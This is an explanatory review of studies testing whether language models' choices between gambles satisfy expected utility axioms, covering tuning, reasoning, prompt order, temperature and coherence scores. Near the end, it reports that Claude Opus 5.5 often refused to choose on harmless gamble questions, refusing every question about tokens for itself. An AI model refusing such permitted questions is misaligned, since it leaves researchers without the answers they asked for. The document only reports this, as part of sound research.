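Language models first learn to predict text, which is called pretraining, and developers then tune them to follow instructions. This tuning can affect how models choose, as can training for mathematical reasoning or with a penalty for incoherence. In an early study of instruction tuning, *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models before and after tuning, using variations on Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio pair. They measured the share of answers that chose the safer option when it was certain, minus the share that chose it when both options were risky. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects would score 0.45 on this measure (80% minus 35%).

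| Model family | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 and 0.67 (two versions) |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

OpenAI had also trained the higher-scoring GPT-3 version with human feedback. The increase for T5 was not statistically significant. GPT-4 still showed the effect, but it scored 0.20, compared with 0.43 for that GPT-3 version, when both models saw one example of the question format.

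A model can score near zero before tuning without being coherent. In another of the tests, the untuned GPT-3 model almost always chose the last option. A model that did the same here would score zero if the order of the options was balanced. The untuned Mistral model's score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the researchers showed it a few examples of the format that were unrelated to lotteries. Mistral, at least, may therefore have had the tendency before tuning, and tuning may only have made it answer the question.

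Three of the same researchers later looked for the source of such biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found that tuning changed the certainty score of a model called OLMo from 0.00 to −0.13, the opposite direction from the earlier results. They then tuned OLMo and T5 again, using each model's original instruction data and the other's. They trained each combination three times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples.

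| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Certainty scores from three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Its own | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 |
| OLMo | T5's | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 |
| T5 | Its own | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 |
| T5 | OLMo's | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 |

Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The researchers concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining. The evidence is much weaker for the certainty effect alone, because changing the seed could reverse the sign of the score. Comparing one untuned model with one tuned model, as in the 2023 paper, can't separate the effect of tuning from variation due to the seed.

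On a broader set of gambles, instruction tuning seems to bring models closer to having a utility function. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) fitted many utility models to choices between randomly generated lotteries and checked how well the best one predicted new choices. Accuracy rose from 70% for the base Llama model to 94% for the instruction-tuned version, and from 75% to 83% for Qwen. Accuracy was 60% for a Llama model trained to reason step by step. The best fit for the instruction-tuned Llama model was a formula that doesn't assign a separate utility to each payoff, so its 94% isn't clear evidence for expected utility theory. Qwen's best fit was an ordinary utility function.

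Wang and colleagues also tried to give models a utility function they had chosen. Showing a model up to 40 example choices in its prompt didn't help. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, worked much better. On new pairs of lotteries, the trained models made the intended choice 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the target function. The target included some randomness, so even perfect knowledge of it would have produced the intended choice only 94% to almost 100% of the time.

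A model can show high agreement of this kind and still have a certainty effect, because randomly generated lotteries rarely form the matched pairs that would reveal one. The new attitudes to risk also spread unevenly. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, the training changed the models' answers about money more than their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life.

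## Tests of language models with pairs of gambles

The direct way to look for Allais's pattern in a language model is to give it the two problems in a matched pair in separate conversations, so that it can't remember the first when it answers the second, and compare the answers. A researcher can also repeat each question many times. Other studies test the axioms one by one, or check how often a model picks the option with the higher average payoff. Their results range from human-like inconsistency to almost perfect calculation, largely because they tested models of different ages and asked different questions.

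### Early tests with Allais's problems

The tests from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (2023), a user told ChatGPT that they preferred a watch to an egg, then asked whether to take a coin flip between a watch and a computer or one between an egg and a computer. ChatGPT recommended the flip with the watch, as the independence axiom requires. This was a logic exercise, since the prompt supplied the preference and ChatGPT only had to apply it.

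*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, also from 2023, used Allais's own paradox and a version of GPT-3.5 called text-davinci-003. The model violated independence in the opposite direction to people, by choosing the gamble over the sure outcome and then the safer of the two risky options. The paper concludes that GPT's choices differ structurally from human choices. This now looks too strong, because Jain and Nielsen's students also violated the axiom more often in the model's direction when given a wide range of gambles.

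In *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024) gave GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) one pair of each kind, with Kahneman and Tversky's original numbers. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0.

| Problem | Average payoff of safer option | Average payoff of riskier option | People choosing riskier option | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
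| Common consequence, one option sure | 2400 | 2409 | 18% | Riskier |
| Common consequence, both risky | 816 | 825 | 83% | Riskier |
| Common ratio, one option sure | 3000 | 3200 | 20% | Riskier |
| Common ratio, both risky | 750 | 800 | 65% | Riskier |

GPT-4 passed both tests by calculating the average payoffs and picking the option with the larger one, even when the difference was only 9 dollars in 2400. In the two problems with a sure outcome, it wrote that a risk-averse person might prefer the certainty, but it chose the gamble.

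GPT-4 failed on Ellsberg's urn, where the proportions of two colours are unknown. It preferred the bet with known odds both times, as most people do, partly on the grounds that the other bet had no chance of winning in the worst case. This fits the maxmin rule, which also passes Allais's test and fails Ellsberg's, although GPT-4's explanation contained errors about the odds. Its answers became consistent when Nobandegani and colleagues added a general principle of rational choice to the prompt. Like the pilot with the watch and the egg, this shows that a model can apply a rule it is given.

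### The source of the 36% figure

The claim that language models violate independence 36% of the time comes from a Research Square preprint by Puutio and Do. They collected 1,600 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and a model they call GPT-Mini, on four subjects. The average violation rate was 36% for Allais-type lotteries, 34% for choices between earlier and later rewards, 33% for gain and loss wording, and 32% for cooperation in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the answers were divided evenly, each model gave 100 on each subject.

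An average rate like this doesn't show which way the models switched, and random variation in their answers could account for all of it. Suppose a model prefers the safer option in both problems of a pair but picks it only 76% of the time. Its two answers will disagree in about 36% of pairs, half of them in each direction, even though its preference never changes.

Puutio and Do note that the rates are close to those of people in laboratories, but human rates vary so much with the choice of gambles that almost any figure between 20% and 50% would resemble some experiment. Puutio and Do also suggest that this irrationality comes from training models to predict the next piece of text. However, all four models had also been through later rounds of tuning, and Itzhak and colleagues found that tuning can change how strongly a model favours certainty. Comparing tuned models with each other can't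 show which stage is responsible.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

*Sparks of Rationality*, from January 2026, tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, complied more with all four axioms than models that answered immediately. For independence, the researchers compared a model's choice between two options with its choice after mixing both with a third. The paper prints this example of a mixed pair:

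- Option A: a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10.
- Option B: a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10.

The prompt also included the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain." Without the shared 33% chance of $10, the choice is between a sure $30 and a sure $20.

This example can't detect a certainty effect, because both of the original options are sure. It tests dominance instead, since option A dominates option B and anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it, whatever they think of risk. The u–v agent with its 10% premium for certainty fails the common-ratio test, but here it takes the $30 and then option A, as do the disappointment-averse agent with λ = 1.5 and the rank-dependent agents.

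The instruction to maximise money creates another problem, because the natural approach is then to calculate the averages ($23.40 and $16.70) and pick the larger. The researchers gave this instruction to know the ranking of the original options in advance, but the axiom doesn't require a particular ranking. A tester can ask which option the model prefers, without stating a goal, and then check whether the preference stays the same when both options are mixed with a third in the same proportion.

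The other items also test something slightly different from the axioms they are named after. For completeness, the researchers asked each question twice with the options in reverse order and counted a changed answer as a violation, so this item largely tests sensitivity to order. For continuity, they offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They varied the chance of winning $30 in steps of five percentage points and checked that the model switched between the two options only once. An agent can switch once and still violate continuity, because no finite set of questions can rule out a jump between the probabilities tested.

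A different experiment in the same paper provides better evidence about a preference for certainty. Models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of a prize, and the prompt stated no goal. The gamble's average payoff was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. With reasoning switched on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff was higher. An agent that required a 10% higher average payoff to give up certainty would have turned down gambles that were 5% or 7.5% better, so this model probably has no certainty premium of that size.

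*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) found more mixed results in twelve models. It described investments by their expected return and standard deviation and required each model to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. The models nearly always preferred an investment with both a higher return and a lower risk, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But how strongly a model favoured an investment could change if the options were reordered or a clearly worse third investment was added. These changes affected the model's choice mainly when it was nearly indifferent.

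All twelve models were risk averse, whereas the Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on was close to risk neutral. One reason may be that a model limited to one token can't write out a calculation. Another is that models seem to be more cautious with investments than with plain gambles.

### Two groups of models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They started from three pairs of gambles, similar to the classic ones but with new numbers. They varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its answer. In some versions, they replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered every version ten times at a temperature of 1.

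For each version, the researchers recorded how often a model chose a given option and correlated these rates with the choices of an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

| Group | Frontier models tested | Correlation with the payoff maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 to 1 |
| Conversational models | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below 0.5 |
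| People | | 0.14 |

The conversational models weren't much like people either; the closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42. The order of the options and the difference between gains and losses both affected conversational models more than people, and barely affected reasoning models. The figure for people is low partly because the researchers chose gambles to bring out human departures from the theory.

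When models saw past payoffs instead of probabilities, all of them made choices less like those of the payoff maximiser. The change was modest for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. Some of the change may be justified, because an outcome with a 70% chance can easily make up 60% or 80% of a list of 20 payoffs.

A model could score a correlation of 1 without always choosing the gamble with the higher average, for example by choosing it 60% of the time in every version. However, Ge and colleagues also measured the average squared difference between the choices, and this measure usually led to the same conclusions.

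Matching the payoff maximiser is a stricter standard than satisfying independence, because it also requires the model to be risk neutral. The common-ratio pair shows how much the two standards can differ.

| Chooser | First problem | Second problem | Satisfies independence? | Matches payoff maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 80% chance of 4000 | 20% chance of 4000 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
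| Cautious but coherent | Sure 3000 | 25% chance of 3000 | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Allais's pattern | Sure 3000 | 20% chance of 4000 | No | 1 of 2 |

The incoherent chooser scores higher on this measure than the cautious one. A model that always matches the payoff maximiser must satisfy independence on the questions asked, but a model whose choices correlate weakly with the maximiser's might satisfy it too. The evidence that conversational models are incoherent is that their choices depend on the order of the options, which no fixed ranking can explain.

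Mathematical training appears to separate the two groups. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while a version of the same model trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like a payoff maximiser. Ge and colleagues found a similar difference between versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. These comparisons don't separate the lasting effect of the training from the effect of writing out a calculation before each answer. In the Qwen3 experiment in *Sparks of Rationality*, switching reasoning on and off in the same model also changed how closely its choices followed average payoffs, so at least part of the difference comes from what the model writes before it chooses.

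### Why larger models sometimes look more human

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta classic questions from psychology, and found that more advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences. Claude 2 answered one of six such questions as most people do, compared with three for Claude 3 Haiku and four for the larger Claude 3 Opus. On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to learn from evidence, more advanced or larger models gave less human-like answers and were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

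The two papers differ mainly because only Ge and colleagues tested reasoning models. The other paper appeared in January 2026, but its models belong to the earlier generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. The papers agree about size, since Ge and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more like people than smaller ones, as well as more like the payoff maximiser.

The studies also measured different things. In one preference question from Bini and colleagues, the participant receives 1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. In another version, the participant receives 2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both are choices between ending up with 1,500 and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000, but most people take the sure gain in the first and the risky loss in the second.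 A model that does the same treats gains and losses differently, which isn't the mistake that Allais's problems test for. The gap between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus is also only one answer out of six.

Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the larger models' preferences more human-like, but they didn't test this. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility theory made its answers only modestly more rational.

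### Results for models from 2026

By late 2026, many models were choosing almost entirely by average payoff when offered a simple gamble or a sure amount. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found this for GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. These models took the gamble in 94% to 99.9% of cases where its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and in at most 10% of cases where it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some older models followed average payoffs less closely.

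Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) published a larger study, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, in November. In their basic task, the model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens (imaginary prizes, not units of text) or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which the model switched. Among full-size OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

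A switch at about 9.5 means the model gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10. At 10 the two options have equal averages, so the model seems to break the tie in favor of certainty. Most models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* also took the sure option when the averages were equal.

An ordinary Allais pair would not reveal a preference for certainty that only affects choices between options with equal average payoffs. A tester could look for such a preference with two problems. The first offers a sure 3200 or an 80% chance of 4000, and the second offers a 25% chance of 3200 or a 20% chance of 4000. Within each problem, the two options have the same average payoff. If a model reliably takes the 3200 option in the first problem and the 4000 option in the second, either it violates independence or it is indifferent between the options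 and has a habit of breaking ties this way.

The basic task can't detect a violation of independence by itself. If a model switches at a sure amount c, expected utility theory requires only that

u(c) = ½u(20) + ½u(0),

and some utility function satisfies this for any c between 0 and 20. The probabilities in the study were always one half, so there was no second problem in which the same options became less likely. A model that calculates averages in every problem will satisfy independence anyway, but the study also found that models don't always do so.

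When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk neutral to giving up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty. The share Claude Sonnet 5 gave up rose from about 10% to 24%. This growing caution can fit a utility function, so it isn't a sign of incoherence. But we can't infer from results for small sums how a model will treat large ones.

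Realistic scenarios had little effect on most of the newer models, but Claude Opus 5 became much more cautious in several of the scenarios. In one, a fund manager chooses between two investments for teachers' pensions. Opus 5 wrote that the riskier investment had the higher average return, but that a shortfall would hurt people who couldn't recover from it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse about the pensions, but hardly anywhere else.

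Better arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the change from older models. In the written explanations that Mikaelson and colleagues examined, most older models calculated the averages correctly even when they chose the gamble with the lower average, but then gave details of the scenario priority over the numbers. When GPT models chose the gamble with the higher average, the share of their explanations that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written explanations aren't always a reliable guide to why a model made a choice, but these fit the pattern in the models' choices.

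Reasoning doesn't remove every inconsistency. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a preregistered experiment with 25,920 questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In each of 28 pairs of gambles, one offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a smaller chance of a larger prize. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each.

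If a model chooses the safer gamble with probability q and prices it higher with probability r, then its choices and prices disagree with probability

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r.

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose safer gamble, priced riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose riskier gamble, priced safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
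| Minimum that random variation can't explain | 34.2% | 27.1% |

People show the same main pattern, which psychologists call preference reversal. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble but prices it at $6 and the riskier one at $7. If the prices are accurate, the riskier gamble is as good as $7, which is better than $6, which is as good as the safer gamble. The model therefore has a circular preference. (It may instead have treated the price as an opening bid in a negotiation, in which case the price isn't a measure of value.)

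The experiment also included eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other, and the models' choices were rarely inconsistent on these. The models could therefore do well on items like the printed example in *Sparks of Rationality* and still have no stable ranking of gambles when one offers a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize.

### How a prompt can create or hide a violation

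Allais's problems appear in many textbooks, often with an explanation of which answers are consistent. A model might repeat the usual human answer or the consistent one without evaluating the gambles. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a similar risk in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, using another famous problem, the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. The average payoff is infinite, but people will pay only a small sum to play.

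At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models offered a finite sum for the original game, and the median was $10. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes it less valuable, 26 of the models offered its average payoff, $21. A person who would pay $10 for the full game should not pay more for a shorter one. The models seem to have given a familiar answer to the original problem but calculated one for the new version. The format may have contributed, since the prompt required a specific number of dollars, which ruled out an infinite answer. Tests with Allais pairs can guard against familiar answers by using many new combinations of prizes and probabilities, as Ge and colleagues did on a small scale.

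The order of the options can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. *Sparks of Rationality* found that, in a test with Ellsberg-style urns, the version of Olmo 3 without reasoning mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem not to avoid unknown odds. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models from 2026 differed widely in their sensitivity to details like this. The table shows how many tokens the switching point moved.

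| Model | Spread across repeated tests | Effect of reversing the options | Effect of showing all sure amounts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

Random sampling creates a different problem. A language model assigns a score to each possible next token. If only two answers are possible and their scores differ by d, the model gives the higher-scoring answer with probability

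P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)),

where τ is the temperature. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out, this is the same formula that economists use for noisy human choices. Suppose the safer option leads by 2 when it is sure and by 0.5 when both options are risky. At a temperature of 1, the model then makes mistakes as often as the noisy expected utility maximiser whose errors imitate Allais's pattern. At a temperature close to 0, it picks the safer option every time and passes the test.

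Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can turn a slight bias into a consistent choice. Suppose the same model adds 1 to the score of whichever option comes first. If the safer option comes second in both problems, it leads by 1 in the first problem and trails by 0.5 in the second. The model then always picks the sure outcome in the first and the riskier gamble in the second, which looks like Allais's pattern. If the safer option comes first, it leads by 3 and 1.5, and the pattern disappears. Testers should therefore present the options in both orders and report the share of each answer, not just the most common one.

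Small changes in wording matter most when a scenario doesn't make the model's goal clear. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, such as a decision about farm policy, most of the variation came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise a particular quantity. This is another reason to be careful with independence items that tell a model to maximise money. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which tested GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also found that the effect of gain and loss wording depended on the scenario. In *Sparks of Rationality*, a Qwen3 model told to act mildly afraid never gambled.

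### Whose preferences the model expresses

A model that answers a question about gambles might be choosing for itself, advising the user or predicting what people usually do. Mikaelson and colleagues specified who would receive the tokens and found that this changed the switching point for five of nine models. These are some of the results for the gamble with an average of 10 tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
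|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Kimi K3 would usually turn down a sure 9 tokens for itself but accept them for a person. These choices are not incoherent together, since the person may have a different utility function. But if a researcher asks what the model would choose in one problem of an Allais pair and what the user should do in the other, the answers can look like a violation of the independence axiom. Following Andrews's advice to give the model one fixed role avoids this.

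Some models reason that they have no preferences to express. When *Sparks of Rationality* asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $20 and $30, the model reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. A tester who saw only the final answer would count it as an ordinary preference for more money.

Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. It refused every question about tokens for itself when the tokens had no further use, and 69% of the matching questions about tokens for a person. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues left this model out of their main analysis. If they had kept the model and dropped only its refusals, nearly all its remaining answers about autonomy would have come from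 prompts with the sure option first.

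## Measuring how far a model is from expected utility

A matched pair of gambles shows only whether some utility function fits the model's answers. With enough pairs, nearly every model will fail somewhere, so a model that errs once in a thousand close decisions gets the same result as one that answers at random. Helzner argues that such a result leaves out the most useful information, which is how closely and how reliably the choices follow expected utility theory.

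Several researchers have therefore proposed scores. The scores measure quite different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The most direct approach is to look for a utility function and see how well it predicts a model's choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and calculated how often a model chose each outcome in a pair.

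They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

P = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(d) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below d. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the choices. Larger models' choices were easier to predict this way, and for the largest models less than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

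To test expected utility theory, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, to their list of risk-free outcomes. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were one more outcome, then compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This trend also held when the prompt gave no probabilities, for example when they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the average over individual candidates.

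This comparison can detect a preference for certainty. The u–v agent with the 10% premium values a sure $100 at 110, so the average value of the two outcomes in an even chance of $100 or nothing is 55. The agent values the gamble at 50. But Mazeika and colleagues report the average size of the gap without its direction, so a steady premium for certainty would look the same as random scatter.

A gap can also come from a difference in scale. The fitted numbers depend on how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities depend on trade-offs between lotteries. Suppose each fitted number were the square of the utility that explains the model's choices between lotteries. A lottery with an even chance of the best outcome (utility 1) or the worst (utility 0) has an expected utility of 0.5, so its fitted number would be 0.25, but the average of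 its outcomes' fitted numbers would be 0.5. The model would show a large gap even though it satisfied independence perfectly, so a large gap is weaker evidence against the theory than a small gap is for it.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, measured the strength of evidence rather than goodness of fit. They gave Llama 2 and Llama 3 models pairs of gambles to choose between and calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well a transitive and an unrestricted account predict their choices. Only 11 of 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all for versions tuned for chat or instructions. But a Bayes factor doesn't measure how large a violation is, since with enough questions even a tiny, consistent violation will produce an extreme Bayes factor.

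### Strengthening and weakening the options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that a good fit to a fixed list shows much. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. A hypothetical ladder of statements about cleaning up a river might run from water that no longer smells to water that people can drink. After checking the results with another model, they kept 100 of these seven-rung ladders.

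Each rung was then compared with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 rows of seven win rates for each model. A row passes if the win rate never falls on the way up the ladder. A row of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fails because the win rate drops from 50% to 48%.

| Model | Rows passing without reasoning | Rows passing with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
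| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with model size, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-size model in both columns. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent, and the smallest with reasoning beat the largest without it. But GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

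The models could identify the better rungs. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it picked the higher one 99% of the time. If a model prefers the improved statement to the original, the original to an outside statement, and the outside statement to the improved one, its preferences are circular. But a row can fail without circular preferences. If the improvement lowers the ladder statement's win rate against the outside one from 80% to 70%, the model still prefers the ladder's statement both times.

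Passing every step is a harsh test because chance alone can produce a fall. If a model's true win rate were 50% on two neighbouring rungs and its answers were independent, 20 comparisons for each rung would show a fall 44% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which limits this noise, and also used more forgiving measures. The models clearly responded to the ladders, though not at every step. On average, the closest never-falling curve accounted for 93% of the variation in a row, and 77% of rows had a statistically reliable upward trend.

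The test is lenient in one respect, because a flat row passes: a model that rejects the ladder's statement on all seven rungs gets full marks. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but it also had the flattest curves and, with reasoning, the lowest share of rows with a reliable trend (58%). Reasoning also lowered this share for all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from flatter rows.

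These results don't necessarily conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' low rate of cycles. Neighbouring rungs usually differ much less than outcomes drawn at random from a long list, and a row of seven gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a triple does. The pass rate also varied by topic. With reasoning on, it averaged 89% for ladders about life and species but only 39% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that models reproduce real disagreements in the text they learned from.

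Because none of the ladders includes a lottery, they test only whether a model has a stable ranking of outcomes. Expected utility theory requires such a ranking before independence can apply.

### Contradictions in what a model buys

Andrews proposes a test in which a model divides a budget between assets, each of which pays 1 per unit in one state of the world and nothing in the others. The tester changes the prices and looks for purchases that no expected utility maximiser could make. The test relies on a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito.

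Suppose there are two states and an agent makes these purchases.

| Purchase | Prices (state 1, state 2) | Units bought (state 1, state 2) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1 | 15, 10 | 40 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 10, 15 | 40 |

Both times it buys more of the dearer asset. The first purchase makes sense if the agent thinks state 1 is much more likely. A cautious expected utility maximiser spends its money so that the last unit spent does equal good in either state. The ratio of the prices must therefore equal the ratio of each state's probability multiplied by the value of extra money there:

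2/1 = π₁u′(15) / π₂u′(10).

Here π₁ and π₂ are the agent's probabilities for the two states, and u′(x) is the value of a little more money to someone who already has x. For a cautious agent, u′(15) is no greater than u′(10), so π₁ must be at least twice π₂. By the same reasoning, the second purchase requires π₂ to be at least twice π₁, and no beliefs satisfy both conditions.

Echenique and Saito's condition generalises this argument. The tester lists pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff first, so that each state and each purchase supplies the first payoff as often as the second. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the first payoff by the price of the second, then multiplies these ratios together. The product must never exceed 1. In the example, each purchase supplies one pair, 15 and 10, and the product is 2 × 2 = 4, which violates the condition. The unknown probabilities cancel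 out because each state appears equally often in both positions, so the tester doesn't have to guess them. If every such product is at most 1, some set of beliefs and some utility function that never gets steeper explain all the purchases.

To turn this condition into a score, Andrews multiplies the first payoff in each pair by a number e between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the second. The index E is the largest e at which no violation remains. In the example, 15e must not exceed 10, so E is 2/3 and the penalty, 1 − E, is 1/3. If the agent had bought 13.5 and 13 units and then 13 and 13.5, the price product would still be 4, but E would be about 0.96 and the penalty about 0.04. An earlier index by Echenique, Saito and Taisuke Imai gives these two cases the same score, because it depends only on which payoffs are larger.

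No utility function over bundles, expected or otherwise, explains the purchases in the table, so we can't attribute them to a failure of the independence axiom. At the first prices, the agent spent 40 on the first bundle when it could have bought the second for 35. At the second prices, it bought the second bundle when the first was cheaper. The agent scores 35/40, or 0.875, on the budget-shrinking measure that Dembo and colleagues used for their students.

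If the second budget doubles to 80 and the agent buys 20 and 30 units, the second bundle becomes too expensive for the first budget. The direct contradiction then disappears, and the budget-shrinking score rises to 1. The price product is still 4 and E is still 2/3, because the two purchases still require opposite beliefs. A tester therefore needs both the budget-shrinking score and E to tell a failure of expected utility theory from a more basic failure.

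The budget-shrinking score can miss a contradiction when the bundle chosen in one decision would cost exactly the full budget in another. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range removes this problem, as long as the agent always spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on its own prices and budget.

Andrews also suggests using such penalties in training, and counting it as a violation if a model answers differently when the same problem is reworded. A second model could search for problems that expose contradictions. But the penalty alone is easy to satisfy, because an agent that always buys equal payoffs in both states has a perfect E while ignoring prices. The theorem also covers only utility functions that never get steeper, so a coherent agent that likes risk may fail the test. In August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied this test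 to a language model.

### How sharply choices follow expected utility

Helzner's score, α, is the sensitivity to differences in expected utility in the logistic rule for noisy choices. With any number of options, the chance of choosing option r is

P(r) = e^(α·EU(r)) / Σ e^(α·EU(s)),

where the sum covers every option s on offer. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Without a fixed scale, doubling every utility would halve α and leave all the choices unchanged. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random. If one of two options is better by 0.2, the agent picks it 73% of the time at α = 5 and 98% of the time at α = 20.

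A tester can estimate α quite precisely without learning much about what the agent believes or wants. Suppose an agent believes that forwarding an insurance claim has probability q of a fairly good result, with utility v, and otherwise leads to the worst result, with utility 0. The expected utility of forwarding is qv, which is 0.4 both for an agent with q = 0.5 and v = 0.8 and for one with q = 0.8 and v = 0.5. The tester can infer the 0.4 from either agent's choices, but not the separate values of q and v.

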